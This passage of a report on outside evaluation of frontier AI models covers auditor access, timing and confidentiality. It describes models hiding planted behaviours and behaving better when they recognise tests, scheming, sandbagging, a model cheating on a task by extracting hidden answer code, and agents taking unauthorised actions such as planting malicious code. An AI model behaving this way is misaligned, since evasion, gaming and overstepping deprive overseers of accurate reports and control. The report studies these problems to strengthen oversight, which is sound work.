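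Removing safeguards can also damage a model. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning meant only to add harmless quirks lowered two honest models' scores on hacking tasks by about ten percentage points. Evaluators should therefore give the versions with and without safeguards ordinary questions too, to check that a low score on dangerous ones doesn't come from the damage.

### When prompts did better than internals

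More access doesn't always help. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, then had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

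| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that made the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that made the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that chose the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of an automated tester's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| A tool that changed activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

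The three best tools did not use the model's internals. On one group of relatively easy models, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more effectively not to confess, those tools lowered the average success rate by between three and four percentage points.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in three kinds of model that concealed a fact, such as the user's gender. Tools for reading the models' internals helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but choosing the opening words of the model's reply worked better.

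These results don't justify giving evaluators only what customers get. Both groups classify methods such as choosing the opening words of the model's reply as black-box, but many products don't allow them. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it gave black-box access while withholding the methods that worked best.

For much simpler models, access to the internals may add almost nothing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, planted relationships in small networks that predicted patients' deaths. An AI auditor that could run calculations found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and did as well with only the network's predictions as with its weights. When it had the weights but couldn't run calculations, it became unreliable on networks of about 3,500 weights. The larger networks had only 20 inputs, so a computer could sample the possible input values fairly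 thoroughly, which is impossible with a language model's prompts.

### How far more data can replace access

If a developer refuses to share a model's internals, an evaluator might be able to compensate by running more tests. Goyal and colleagues measured when this works by varying access, data and computing power together. "Data" here means the queries or transcripts an auditor can collect, not the model's training data.

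For each combination they trained many detectors, and kept the best score:

P(access, data, computing)

If two combinations of resources give the same P, an auditor can substitute one for the other. P is measured experimentally and doesn't prove a general rule. It is a lower bound on what auditors can achieve with those resources, because someone might design a better detector.

They tried three auditing tasks. The first was to estimate how far a small model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The second was to notice when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different query. The third was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

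| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data or computing |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Error fell by 0.04–0.10 with more queries, if the detector was large enough, and by 0.02–0.10 with a larger detector |
| Substituted responses | Score rose by 0.08 with the model's raw score, 0.06 with its last hidden layer and 0.05 with its first | Little gain beyond about 100 queries per model or from larger detectors |
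| Lies | Score rose by 0.13 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

The score in the last two rows is the chance that the detector rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

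In the first task, the answer is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor needs only the outputs, and more queries make the averages more precise. In the second task, the developer reports a plausible yes or no, and an auditor who sees only that answer does no better than guessing, no matter how many responses they collect.

Lie detection falls in between. On average, detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer on average, although it did for Mistral, one of the four models. A developer could apparently provide most of the benefit by sharing activations from one layer and keeping the rest private.

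That holds only if the evaluator knows what kind of lie to look for. When Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors on new kinds of lies, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind the score was close to chance. More data often made this worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the detectors had learned details of the lies they were trained on. A developer that shares activations should therefore also let evaluators collect varied examples of misbehaviour.

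The three tasks didn't include training records, internal reports or interviews. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documents and logs, but the exchange rates don't yet cover the documents that developers are most reluctant to share.

### Models that recognise tests

More prompts also won't help if the model recognises when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume this affects every black-box result.

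A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that a task looks like a test, which Apollo calls verbalised awareness. To learn whether this affected behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could read the reasoning but not edit it would have measured only the 13.2% rate.

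A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unstated awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Another method, which turns activations into written explanations, found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations. If a developer can change a model's activations to suppress its awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

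The o3 experiment is good evidence that spoken awareness can hide misbehaviour. The evidence on unspoken awareness is more limited because it depends on the detectors being right. When Anthropic suppressed awareness inside Mythos Preview and an earlier model, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. This suggests that unspoken awareness matters too, but a developer ran the experiment, and nobody has compared the verdicts of outside evaluators who could suppress awareness with the verdicts of those who couldn't.

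These tools can also mislead evaluators. In the sandbagging game, a harmless habit of using double negatives triggered the deception detectors. In *AuditBench*, changing models' activations to make them more honest often made them report faults they didn't have. Evaluators who suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested should therefore make the same change to a model they have good reason to trust. If that model also starts to misbehave, the change may be the cause.

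### Access without the means to use it

The main sceptical point is the title of a 2026 Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. The article is about how to make evaluators' results useful now that leading companies have promised access to their operations.

Auditors can have the evidence and still miss the fault. One *AuditBench* model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A tool for reading the model's activations gave the auditing agent a strong clue, the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

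Extra material can also distract auditors. With the summaries of earlier conversations, the agent was more likely to notice that a model deferred to users who were wrong, doing so in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it noticed a model's concern for animals in only 37 runs instead of 60. Agents with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to giving evaluators a company's internal test results, and the overall success rate fell. This is another reason for evaluators to finish some of their own tests before they see such results.

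A small team may not have time to read what it receives. The auditors in the sandbagging game ran out of time for useful tests. If they had also received 2,000 pages of training records, reading them at three minutes a page would have taken 100 of their first 160 hours.

AI can speed up the work, but it may produce false leads. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had an AI auditor query models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported 1,089 problems that could be checked against the model, and 60% of them failed the check. Most of those that failed were real but very small, while 15% of all 1,089 described something that wasn't found in the model. On average, the auditor listed more problems for models without a planted flaw than for those with one.

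A program could check each claim in that experiment, but a person would have to check a claim that a company's staff ignore certain alerts. Evaluators therefore need staff and time as well as records. The sceptical evidence supports providing staff and time, and gives a developer little reason to refuse records to a team that can use them.

### Whether the games resemble real reviews

In a game, the auditors usually know there is something to find. Every *AuditBench* model has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses. A real model may have no serious fault or several, and evaluators who make ten guesses in a report will probably lose the company's trust. The sandbagging game was more realistic because it included honest models. Three of the auditors' four mistakes in its first phase were false accusations.

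The results also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. Across all its tools, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. That 29-point gap is larger than the 22.5 points the agent gained overall from its best tool. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which describes audits of models with planted clinical biases, the success of black-box audits correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model put its bias into words. Researchers who happen to build test models that readily state their biases could therefore make prompting look more effective than it is.

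It is unclear whether real faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief training on a single behaviour can leave clear traces in a model, which would make their test models easier to audit than real ones. Taylor and colleagues had people train models to fool the auditors, and such deliberate faults may be harder to detect than accidental ones. Both groups used models far smaller than frontier ones. The *AuditBench* agent also ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools.

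### What remains to be tested

Three kinds of access have changed results in experiments. Fine-tuning exposed abilities that prompts had missed, editing a model's reasoning revealed more misbehaviour, and access to activations made familiar kinds of lies easier to detect. Comparing a model with and without safeguards can also change conclusions about what it knows. Weights and training data together seem to have helped in the Marks game, but nobody can tell which mattered.

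There are arguments for giving evaluators most kinds of paperwork and letting them talk to staff, but no demonstration that either changes what they find. The paperwork includes training records on their own, details of the deployment set-up and full internal test results. Some of the arguments are good, such as the case for checking a company's procedures on site, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also makes. But METR's visit to Anthropic had no remote team for comparison, so it can't show whether being on site changed what the evaluators found.

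An experiment could separate the effects of access and paperwork by dividing teams into four groups:

| | No company documents | Training records and internal results |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Fine-tuning and activations | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Every team would have the same number of hours. Some models would have planted faults, some would have accidental faults that the developer discovered later, and some would have no known fault. The organisers would count false alarms as well as discoveries.

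This would take many audits. If documents raised the success rate from 35% to 55%, the organisers would need about 93 audits with documents and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 240 person-hours each, as in the sandbagging game, the audits would take around 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of work for one person. AI auditors could do most of the audits, with a few human teams to check whether the results carry over to human auditors.

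Evaluators could also gather evidence on this during real reviews, with little extra work, by recording their verdict before reading the company's documents and again afterwards. The documents have to come second because evaluators can't forget what they have read. Some teams should get the same extra time without the documents before giving their second verdict, so that nobody mistakes the benefit of more time for the benefit of more information.

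## How early evaluators need the information

Evaluators can find a serious fault too late for anyone to do anything about it. If they report a weakness in a model's safeguards the day before launch, the company has to postpone the launch or release the model with the weakness. A finding can change a decision only if evaluators have time to reach it and the company has time to act on it:

latest useful date = date of the decision − time to review − time to repair

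If a review takes 20 working days and fixing the problems it finds takes another 10, evaluators need the material six weeks before release. Nobody knows either figure in advance, but if evaluators get only enough time for the review, they will deliver their findings on launch day, with no time left for fixes before release.

### How long evaluators have had before release

Companies and evaluators sometimes publish how long outsiders had with a new model. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect these figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and checked some by hand. The list runs to April 2026 and includes only evaluations with a published length, so they may not be typical.

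| Model and release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
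| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

Only METR's access to GPT-5 comes close to the EU Code's guideline of 20 business days. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Even in this case, OpenAI had six days to act on the results, which is enough to adjust a filter but probably not to retrain a model.

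Evaluators have received better material for some later models. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide for outside assessors and updated answers to its questionnaire. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included evaluations by the British institute and Apollo. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the same month without the institute's tests, but reported that METR's tests supported the company's view that the model posed a low risk in automating AI research.

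### What a short window leaves undone

The reviews of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much evaluators can learn in a few days. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says they were done on "fairly short notice". The British institute received a snapshot on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. It found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo saw no strategic deception on its tests, while other models had deceived up to 12% of the time. But Apollo couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

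Both organisations quickly noticed the complication. To learn how much it mattered, they would have had to suppress the model's awareness or build more realistic tests, and then run everything again.

Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. This is the clearest published case of a short access period changing the outcome of a review, though Apollo might still have been uncertain with more time.

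Tests that worked on one model can also fail on the next. When METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated task length depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Evaluators would have to close each loophole, check that the model hadn't found another, and repeat the tasks to get a firmer estimate.

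The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives rough durations for three tiers of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days. Standard tests, with some manual work, take one to two weeks. The deepest tests take several weeks and may include studies of whether people do a task better with the model's help. Worrying or surprising results at one tier trigger testing at the next.

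If the tiers took 3, 8 and 15 working days, a model that raised concern at each would need 26 working days of testing. An evaluator with three days could finish the first tier but would have no time to follow up on what it found.

Evaluators also need time to read documents, which leaves them less time for testing. Larger teams can divide the work, but someone still has to connect a remark in a training record with an odd test result.

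Preparation saves some of this time, though evaluators can't prepare for a fault that nobody expects. The institute designs its tests, has them reviewed and drafts the form of its report before the model arrives. It also wants technical discussions with the company's staff before testing begins. A company can describe a model's tools, expected abilities and planned safeguards during training, so evaluators can choose suitable tests before they get access to the model.

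### Testing an earlier version

If evaluators start much earlier, they may test a version of the model that customers never use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly even during the last 20 business days before release. An evaluator could then report a fault the company has already fixed, or clear a model that later becomes more dangerous.

The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the one the company will release. It called the definition of "similar enough" an open scientific question.

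Suppose evaluators spend four weeks on an earlier version, which answers 40% of 1,000 virology questions correctly. They then repeat a random 200 of the questions on the final model. Chance could move the score by about seven percentage points in either direction, so they could easily miss a real rise to 45%. Repeating all 1,000 questions would reduce the margin to about three points. Since automated tests take little work to repeat, evaluators should run them in full on both versions and use the earlier version for slow work, such as having experts question the model and running human studies.

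An early version of a model is probably a better guide to what the final model knows than to how it behaves, because companies often finish refusal training and safeguards late.

Anthropic found no significant differences between the Sonnet 4.5 snapshots it had shared and the released model on the dimensions it or the evaluators had studied. That supports testing late snapshots, but it is little evidence about versions months older, and Anthropic made the comparison itself. A company that offers an earlier version could list every later change, so that evaluators know which tests to repeat.

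### What evaluators might see only during training

Even a perfect test of the final model may come too late to reveal some faults. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders examine the training that leads up to a release. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities.

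According to Apollo, a scheming model can escape detection at the end of training only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to work out what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may be worse at choosing, or its reasoning may be easier to follow. Further training could then stop the model from writing about its goal without removing the goal, and evaluators who see only the final model would miss it.

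A model's behaviour can change a great deal during training, as evaluation awareness shows. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments reports a finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya about OpenAI's o3. OpenAI was training o3 with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score on the tasks a model attempts. The training was meant to improve o3's capabilities, but stated evaluation awareness rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator would see about 10 mentions in 500 transcripts from before the rise and more than 100 in 500 from after it.

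With checkpoints, an evaluator could find out when the rise happened and ask what the company had changed at that point. But the finding only partly supports Apollo's argument, because o3's awareness became more visible during training. Apollo needs cases in which a behaviour appears, then becomes hidden but persists. Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and wrote in July that nobody had yet seen scheming emerge in the wild.

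Charnock and colleagues also give the example of Hacker-Opus, a model that sought high scores from its graders. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in it, yet the checkpoint showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. This is good evidence that standard tests miss some misalignment, but it doesn't show that running the same tests earlier would help.

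Apollo Research describes three kinds of training-run assessment:

- **Checkpoint tests.** The evaluator writes a fixed set of tests, and the company runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the responses. Better still, the evaluator queries the checkpoints directly and can follow up on anything strange. Apollo thinks companies should pilot the simpler version immediately.
- **Data inspections** cover the training examples, the tasks used in reinforcement learning, the scoring rules and records of the model's attempts. A checkpoint test can show that a model games evaluations. Only the records can show whether training repeatedly rewarded it for doing so.
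- **Process reviews.** The company keeps a log of the problems it noticed during training and what it did about them, and shares the log with the evaluator.

The log matters because repairs that are reasonable individually can together cause a problem. A company that sees alarming reasoning may fix the fault by training the model on more acceptable reasoning, but doing this many times may gradually teach the model to keep alarming thoughts out of its chain of thought. METR needed to know about this kind of training when it evaluated GPT-5.

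Apollo concedes that developers know their own training far better than outsiders can, but argues that developers mostly look for faults that hurt the product and have little commercial reason to search for scheming that nobody can see. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic already reviews its training tasks for bad incentives, but has not measured how well the process works and has failed to catch some problematic tasks before training. An outside evaluator might catch some of these, but nobody has tested this. Apollo also has an interest in the answer because it intends to conduct such assessments.

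Under the proposal, evaluators can examine checkpoints while training continues, so they get more time without the usual delay to the finished model. To limit the secrets at risk, a first trial could cover an old training run, or only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

### Models that staff already use

A timetable that counts back from release can miss harm from internal use, which can begin before customers get the model. A growing number of Anthropic's staff used early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the late stages of its training. Anthropic ran an automated monitor on about 10% of the model's actions in its programming tool and collected hundreds of reports from staff. The British institute received its snapshot a week before launch, so any harm from internal use could have happened before outsiders saw the model.

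Release dates can also move, and some models are never released. The first day staff or agents can use a model for real work is a better starting point for reviews of internal risk, because it comes earlier and doesn't depend on the company planning a product.

The AI Security Institute suggested other times for testing that don't depend on a launch. Evaluators could test a model when it beats the previous best during training, when the company gives it new tools after release, or when outsiders discover a new way to draw out its abilities.

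### How often to review

In a company that changes its models every few weeks, the choice of schedule can matter more than the length of any one review. Charnock and colleagues compare several schedules, and each invites a different failure:

| Schedule | Main advantage | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, when the developer agrees | Easy to start, useful for pilots | The developer invites evaluators when it expects good news |
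| Periodic, such as every three months | Evaluators can compare results and check repairs | The developer prepares for the visit, and risky changes fall between visits |
| Event-triggered | Evaluators look when the risk has changed | The developer doesn't notice or report the event, or the event is the harm itself |
| Unannounced | Evaluators see ordinary conditions | The developer refuses because visits are costly and disruptive |
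| Continuous | Evaluators can follow changes as they happen | Evaluators run short of staff or grow too close to the company |

Mythos 5.1 shows the problem with access that a company can withdraw for the next model. Weeks before Mythos 5.1 launched, the British institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the company's cyber safeguards, and investigators found no real-world harm.

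Anthropic then reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of a simulation, down from about 80% with Mythos 5. The institute was well placed to check that improvement but didn't get the model before release. As Ticong points out, a later review can still find problems, but it comes too late for the company to change the safeguards before launch.

Periodic audits reduce the company's discretion, but they can easily miss a model. If staff use a model for 60 days before release, an annual audit has about a 16% chance of falling within that period, and a quarterly one about 66%. These figures assume that the company doesn't plan around the audits, but a company that knows the date of an audit could start using a risky model the week after.

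Event triggers would alert evaluators to that model if the company reported it. Some triggers require judgment, such as "a major increase in capability", and a company may sincerely believe it hasn't met one. Others are easier to record automatically, such as the first use of a new model by more than 50 employees, or a change in what an agent can access. Evaluators should rely on this second kind where they can, and occasionally check the records for events the company missed.

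Unannounced visits are most useful for checking things a company can tidy up beforehand, such as documents and staff behaviour. They add less when evaluators want to measure something hard to change quickly, such as a finished model's knowledge of virology. Most of the effort goes into vetting and supervising visitors and arranging equipment at short notice. Much of this is already done for an embedded team, so it could choose at random which logs to open or which meeting to attend.

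Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous review, in which evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Fixed reporting dates also help because a permanent team could otherwise keep collecting evidence and never reach a verdict. Where evaluators can't stay continuously, periodic reviews work best combined with automatic triggers, which can cover the time between visits. Evaluators can then use each visit to find triggers that failed.

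### A timetable

The latest useful date differs for each kind of information, because each kind affects a different decision. A company can filter its training data cheaply before training, but if it learns afterwards that the filtering missed something, it may have to retrain the model. It can often change a safety filter in days.

| Information | Decision it could change | Latest useful point | Support for the timing |
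|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filtering errors | What the model learns | Before the main training run | Indirect |
| Samples of reinforcement learning tasks and scoring rules | Which tasks to repair or drop | Before the company trains on them | Limited |
| Checkpoints with raw chain of thought | Whether to continue or return to an earlier version | During reinforcement learning | Limited |
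| Agents' permissions and monitoring | Who and what may use the model internally | Before wide internal use | Good |
| Safeguard design and error rates | How to strengthen the safeguards | When they first work, with time to repair and retest | Good |
| Log of changes during training | How far to trust the chain of thought | Before evaluators interpret it | Argument only |
| Near-final model, system prompt and tools | Whether to release | About six weeks before release | Limited |
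| Full internal test results | Whether the evaluators missed something | After their first verdict, before their final report | Limited |
| Incident logs and the exact model involved | How to contain and repair the fault | Within days, before records or systems change | Argument only |

The two entries marked "good" are based on real cases. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a review of permissions just before release would have missed it. METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring and the government tests of its safeguards in 2025 both found weaknesses while the company could still fix them, which is the timetable's purpose.

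The evidence for early disclosure about training data is indirect. Che and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge from models trained to forget it, which suggests that removing knowledge later is unreliable. That is a good reason for a company to filter the data early, but it doesn't show that outsiders would improve the filter. For reinforcement learning, the o3 finding and the faulty tasks Anthropic missed show that something worth seeing happens during training. No outside evaluator has yet shown that seeing it leads to a better decision.

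The six weeks for the near-final model are based on an assumption about how long review and repairs take. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that less than two weeks can be too little, but nobody has compared what similar teams find in two, four and six weeks. The entry for internal test results is based on an experiment in which summaries of earlier conversations distracted an AI auditor, and human evaluators may be less easily distracted.

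A developer could test the more doubtful entries with an old training run. It would give one team checkpoints from throughout the run and another team only the final model, and allow both the same number of hours. The developer would choose a run in which it knew a behaviour had appeared and later become harder to see, or train a small model so that this happens. If the first team found the behaviour more often, companies would have a much stronger reason to open live training runs to evaluators.

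The information evaluators need earliest is also among the most sensitive. Evaluators who inspect reinforcement learning tasks and scoring rules months before release learn how a company is training its next model, at the point when a competitor could gain the most from knowing.

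## What evaluators keep after access ends, and whether staging survives it

An evaluator who studies a company's reinforcement learning tasks in March will still remember some of them in September, perhaps while reviewing a competitor. How much this undermines staged disclosure depends on what information evaluators keep and how many evaluators have it.

### What stays with the evaluator

| What lasts | Example | What the developer can do afterwards |
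|---|---|---|
| Records | Notes, transcripts, copies of test results | Require the evaluator to return or delete them |
| Remembered facts | How much of the training data concerns virology | Restrict their use by contract |
| Tacit knowledge | A sense of which alerts the engineers take seriously | Very little |
| Beliefs about the developer's views | "The company thinks this model is safe" | Ask someone else to do the next test |

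In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues give examples of tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach security problems or improve an agent's performance. Evaluators may not realise they have picked this up, so they can't list it when they leave or reliably avoid using it.

Records are the easiest of the four to control, but a developer can't always get even those back. According to RUSI, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

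RUSI's list of security risks includes "access persistence", meaning accounts that still work after the authorised period. Automatic expiry and a checklist for departing evaluators can address this. RUSI treats knowledge as part of a different risk, that someone learns enough about a company's methods to build a similar model. It rates this risk as high for access to training data. Its remedies include need-to-know approval and non-compete clauses, which limit who learns the methods and what they do next but don't remove the knowledge.

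### How knowledge builds up across reviews

The access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what a developer provides for one review. Suppose the team that reviewed Larch 5 at AL3 then reviews Larch 5.1, a minor update, at AL1. The team still remembers the safety filters' thresholds and the make-up of the training data, and much of this probably hasn't changed. The company may record this as an AL1 review even though the evaluators know AL3 material.

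Most standing teams will eventually be in this position. If one review in five goes to AL3, a team has a 67% chance of reaching AL3 at least once in five reviews and an 89% chance in ten. Staging slows a team's learning, but its knowledge keeps growing, apart from what people forget and what goes out of date.

The same evaluators may then review a competitor, where the first company's stages don't apply. If the competitor's engineers describe a problem with their training data, an evaluator may reveal the first company's solution by asking whether they have tried filtering the data again before the second phase.

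### An illustrative calculation

Suppose five evaluators learn a secret that will be valuable for two years, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks it in that time is

1 − 0.99^(5 × 2) = 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

These numbers are invented, but they show why closing an account does so little. The length of the review doesn't appear in the formula. Whether the five had access for three weeks or a year, the exponent counts the years during which they know something valuable. A developer can change the result mainly by deciding how many people to tell, and when:

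| Who learns the secret | Chance of a leak while it is valuable |
|---|---|
| One evaluator | 2.0% |
| Five evaluators | 9.6% |
| Five evaluators, a year later | 4.9% |
| Five evaluators, then another five who replace them after a year | 14.0% |

The last row shows a problem with rotation, which is meant to stop evaluators from growing too close to a company. The first five evaluators still know the secret after they leave, so rotation increases the number of people who know it.

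The example's 1% rate isn't based on data, and a careful organisation's rate could be far lower. Leaks also aren't independent when people share a file server, because one break-in could expose the notes of all five. The formula treats every leak as equally harmful, whether the secret reaches a rival's chief scientist or a friend who has no use for it.

It also leaves out the company's own staff. If ten employees know the secret and leak at the same rate, the chance of a leak is 18% without the five evaluators and 26% with them. If 200 employees know it, the chance is about 98% either way. Evaluators therefore add the most risk when a company has kept a secret among a few people. If most of a company's researchers know something, the company has a weak case for calling it too sensitive for any evaluator.

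### Confidentiality agreements and "residuals"

A confidentiality agreement can forbid evaluators to pass on what they learned. Some agreements weaken this restriction with a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff retain in unaided memory. Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs. Feedback Licenses* (2025) explains that these clauses exist because technical staff who work with another company can't always separate its confidential information from their own know-how. The clauses usually exclude written material, and they don't transfer ownership of the intellectual property.

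The permission can still be very broad. Sample wording in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *More About "Boilerplate" Non-disclosure Agreements* leaves the recipient "free to use, for any purpose" what its people remember, including ideas and know-how. Under such a clause, an evaluator could arguably use a training method it remembers when advising a rival of the developer.

The law firm Farrer & Co advises companies that disclose secrets to strike out the residuals clause. If they can't, Farrer & Co's *Remember remember residuals clauses in NDAs risks and how to manage them* suggests narrowing the clause so that it doesn't cover notes or deliberate memorising. Another law firm, Venable (2018), warns that even a narrowed clause makes a lawsuit harder to win, because it is not enough for the company to prove that the recipient used its information.

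Developers have good reason to leave residuals clauses out of agreements that cover training methods, and Morgan Lewis notes that some parties omit them where the data is highly sensitive. But evaluators need some protection too, because without it they might breach one company's agreement by using what they learned there to improve a test at the next. A narrow clause could let them reuse what they have learned about testing and common types of fault while protecting training methods and product plans.

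Evaluators' legal duty of confidence can also expire while they still remember what they learned. Manatt's *Copying of Unpatented Technology Permitted When Confidentiality Obligations Terminated* describes a case in which an appeals court read an agreement as ending the duty of confidence after two years. OpenAI's published contract excerpt also has a two-year limit, but it keeps protecting trade secrets after that. The continued protection should cover a training method but may not cover an embarrassing test result.

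Even a well-drafted confidentiality agreement works best against deliberate leaks that leave evidence. It would do little to stop an evaluator from inadvertently revealing one developer's information through the questions they ask a rival's engineers.

### Cooling-off periods and separate teams

In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Senior audit staff face a similar one-year wait before taking senior financial jobs at a client. Charnock and colleagues cite both rules as precedents for AI evaluators.

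These rules mainly stop inspectors from going easy on a future employer. They apply to the institution the person inspected, so they don't stop an examiner from taking its secrets to a rival bank. This makes them better evidence for protecting an evaluator's independence than for protecting a developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues also propose a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins one of the developer's competitors, which would address the leak directly. But a one-year ban would cover only half the time that a two-year secret stays valuable, and longer bans would make it harder to recruit from an already small group of experts.

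A cooling-off period also doesn't affect people who remain evaluators and review a competitor the following month. Separate teams for each developer would prevent this. They wouldn't reduce the number of people who know each company's secrets, but nobody would know two companies' secrets at once, so nobody could carry a method from one to the other during a review.

The drawback is that nobody can compare the companies in detail either. An evaluator who has seen how three developers monitor their agents will quickly notice if a fourth does it badly. An evaluation organisation could keep some of this benefit if each team wrote general lessons for the others, such as "check whether an agent can change the label that decides if it gets monitored". Someone would have to check each lesson for secrets before sharing it.

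Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, work under stricter rules. The agency can't send an inspector without the state's consent, partly to protect the state's industrial secrets. Inspectors may visit only agreed points within declared sites, and the state's representatives may go with them. Inspectors can't give back what they learn, so it makes sense for the state to approve them before they learn it.

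The same right would let an AI company reject an evaluator for being too thorough. To limit this, the contract could allow objections only on listed grounds, such as a failed security check or a recent job at a competitor, and evaluators could publish how many people the company has rejected.

### Inspection rooms

Inspection rooms keep records from leaving the building. At American facilities for highly classified information, visitors hand over their personal electronic devices, and staff escort anyone without clearance. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms" to share competitively sensitive information before the deal closes. They log access and prevent anyone from taking material away. Research centres that hold health data screen any results before researchers may take them out.

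Inspection rooms are a good way to share material that is too long to memorise, such as datasets, code, long transcripts or 2,000 pages of training records. They are a poor way to share short descriptions of methods, because someone who reads two pages about a training method can leave knowing how it works.

They can also leave evaluators without the evidence for their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting an outside party hold the notes. The evaluators could then consult them if the company disputes a finding, without keeping their own copies.

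The practices of banks, auditors and nuclear inspectors are weak evidence that inspectors don't leak, because someone who passes on a remembered fact may leave no trace.

### What courts can demand

Evaluators can also be forced to reveal information. In July 2019, the bank Capital One confirmed a data breach. It hired a law firm, and both signed an agreement with the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Customers who sued asked for Mandiant's report, which Capital One argued was legally protected as work prepared for litigation.

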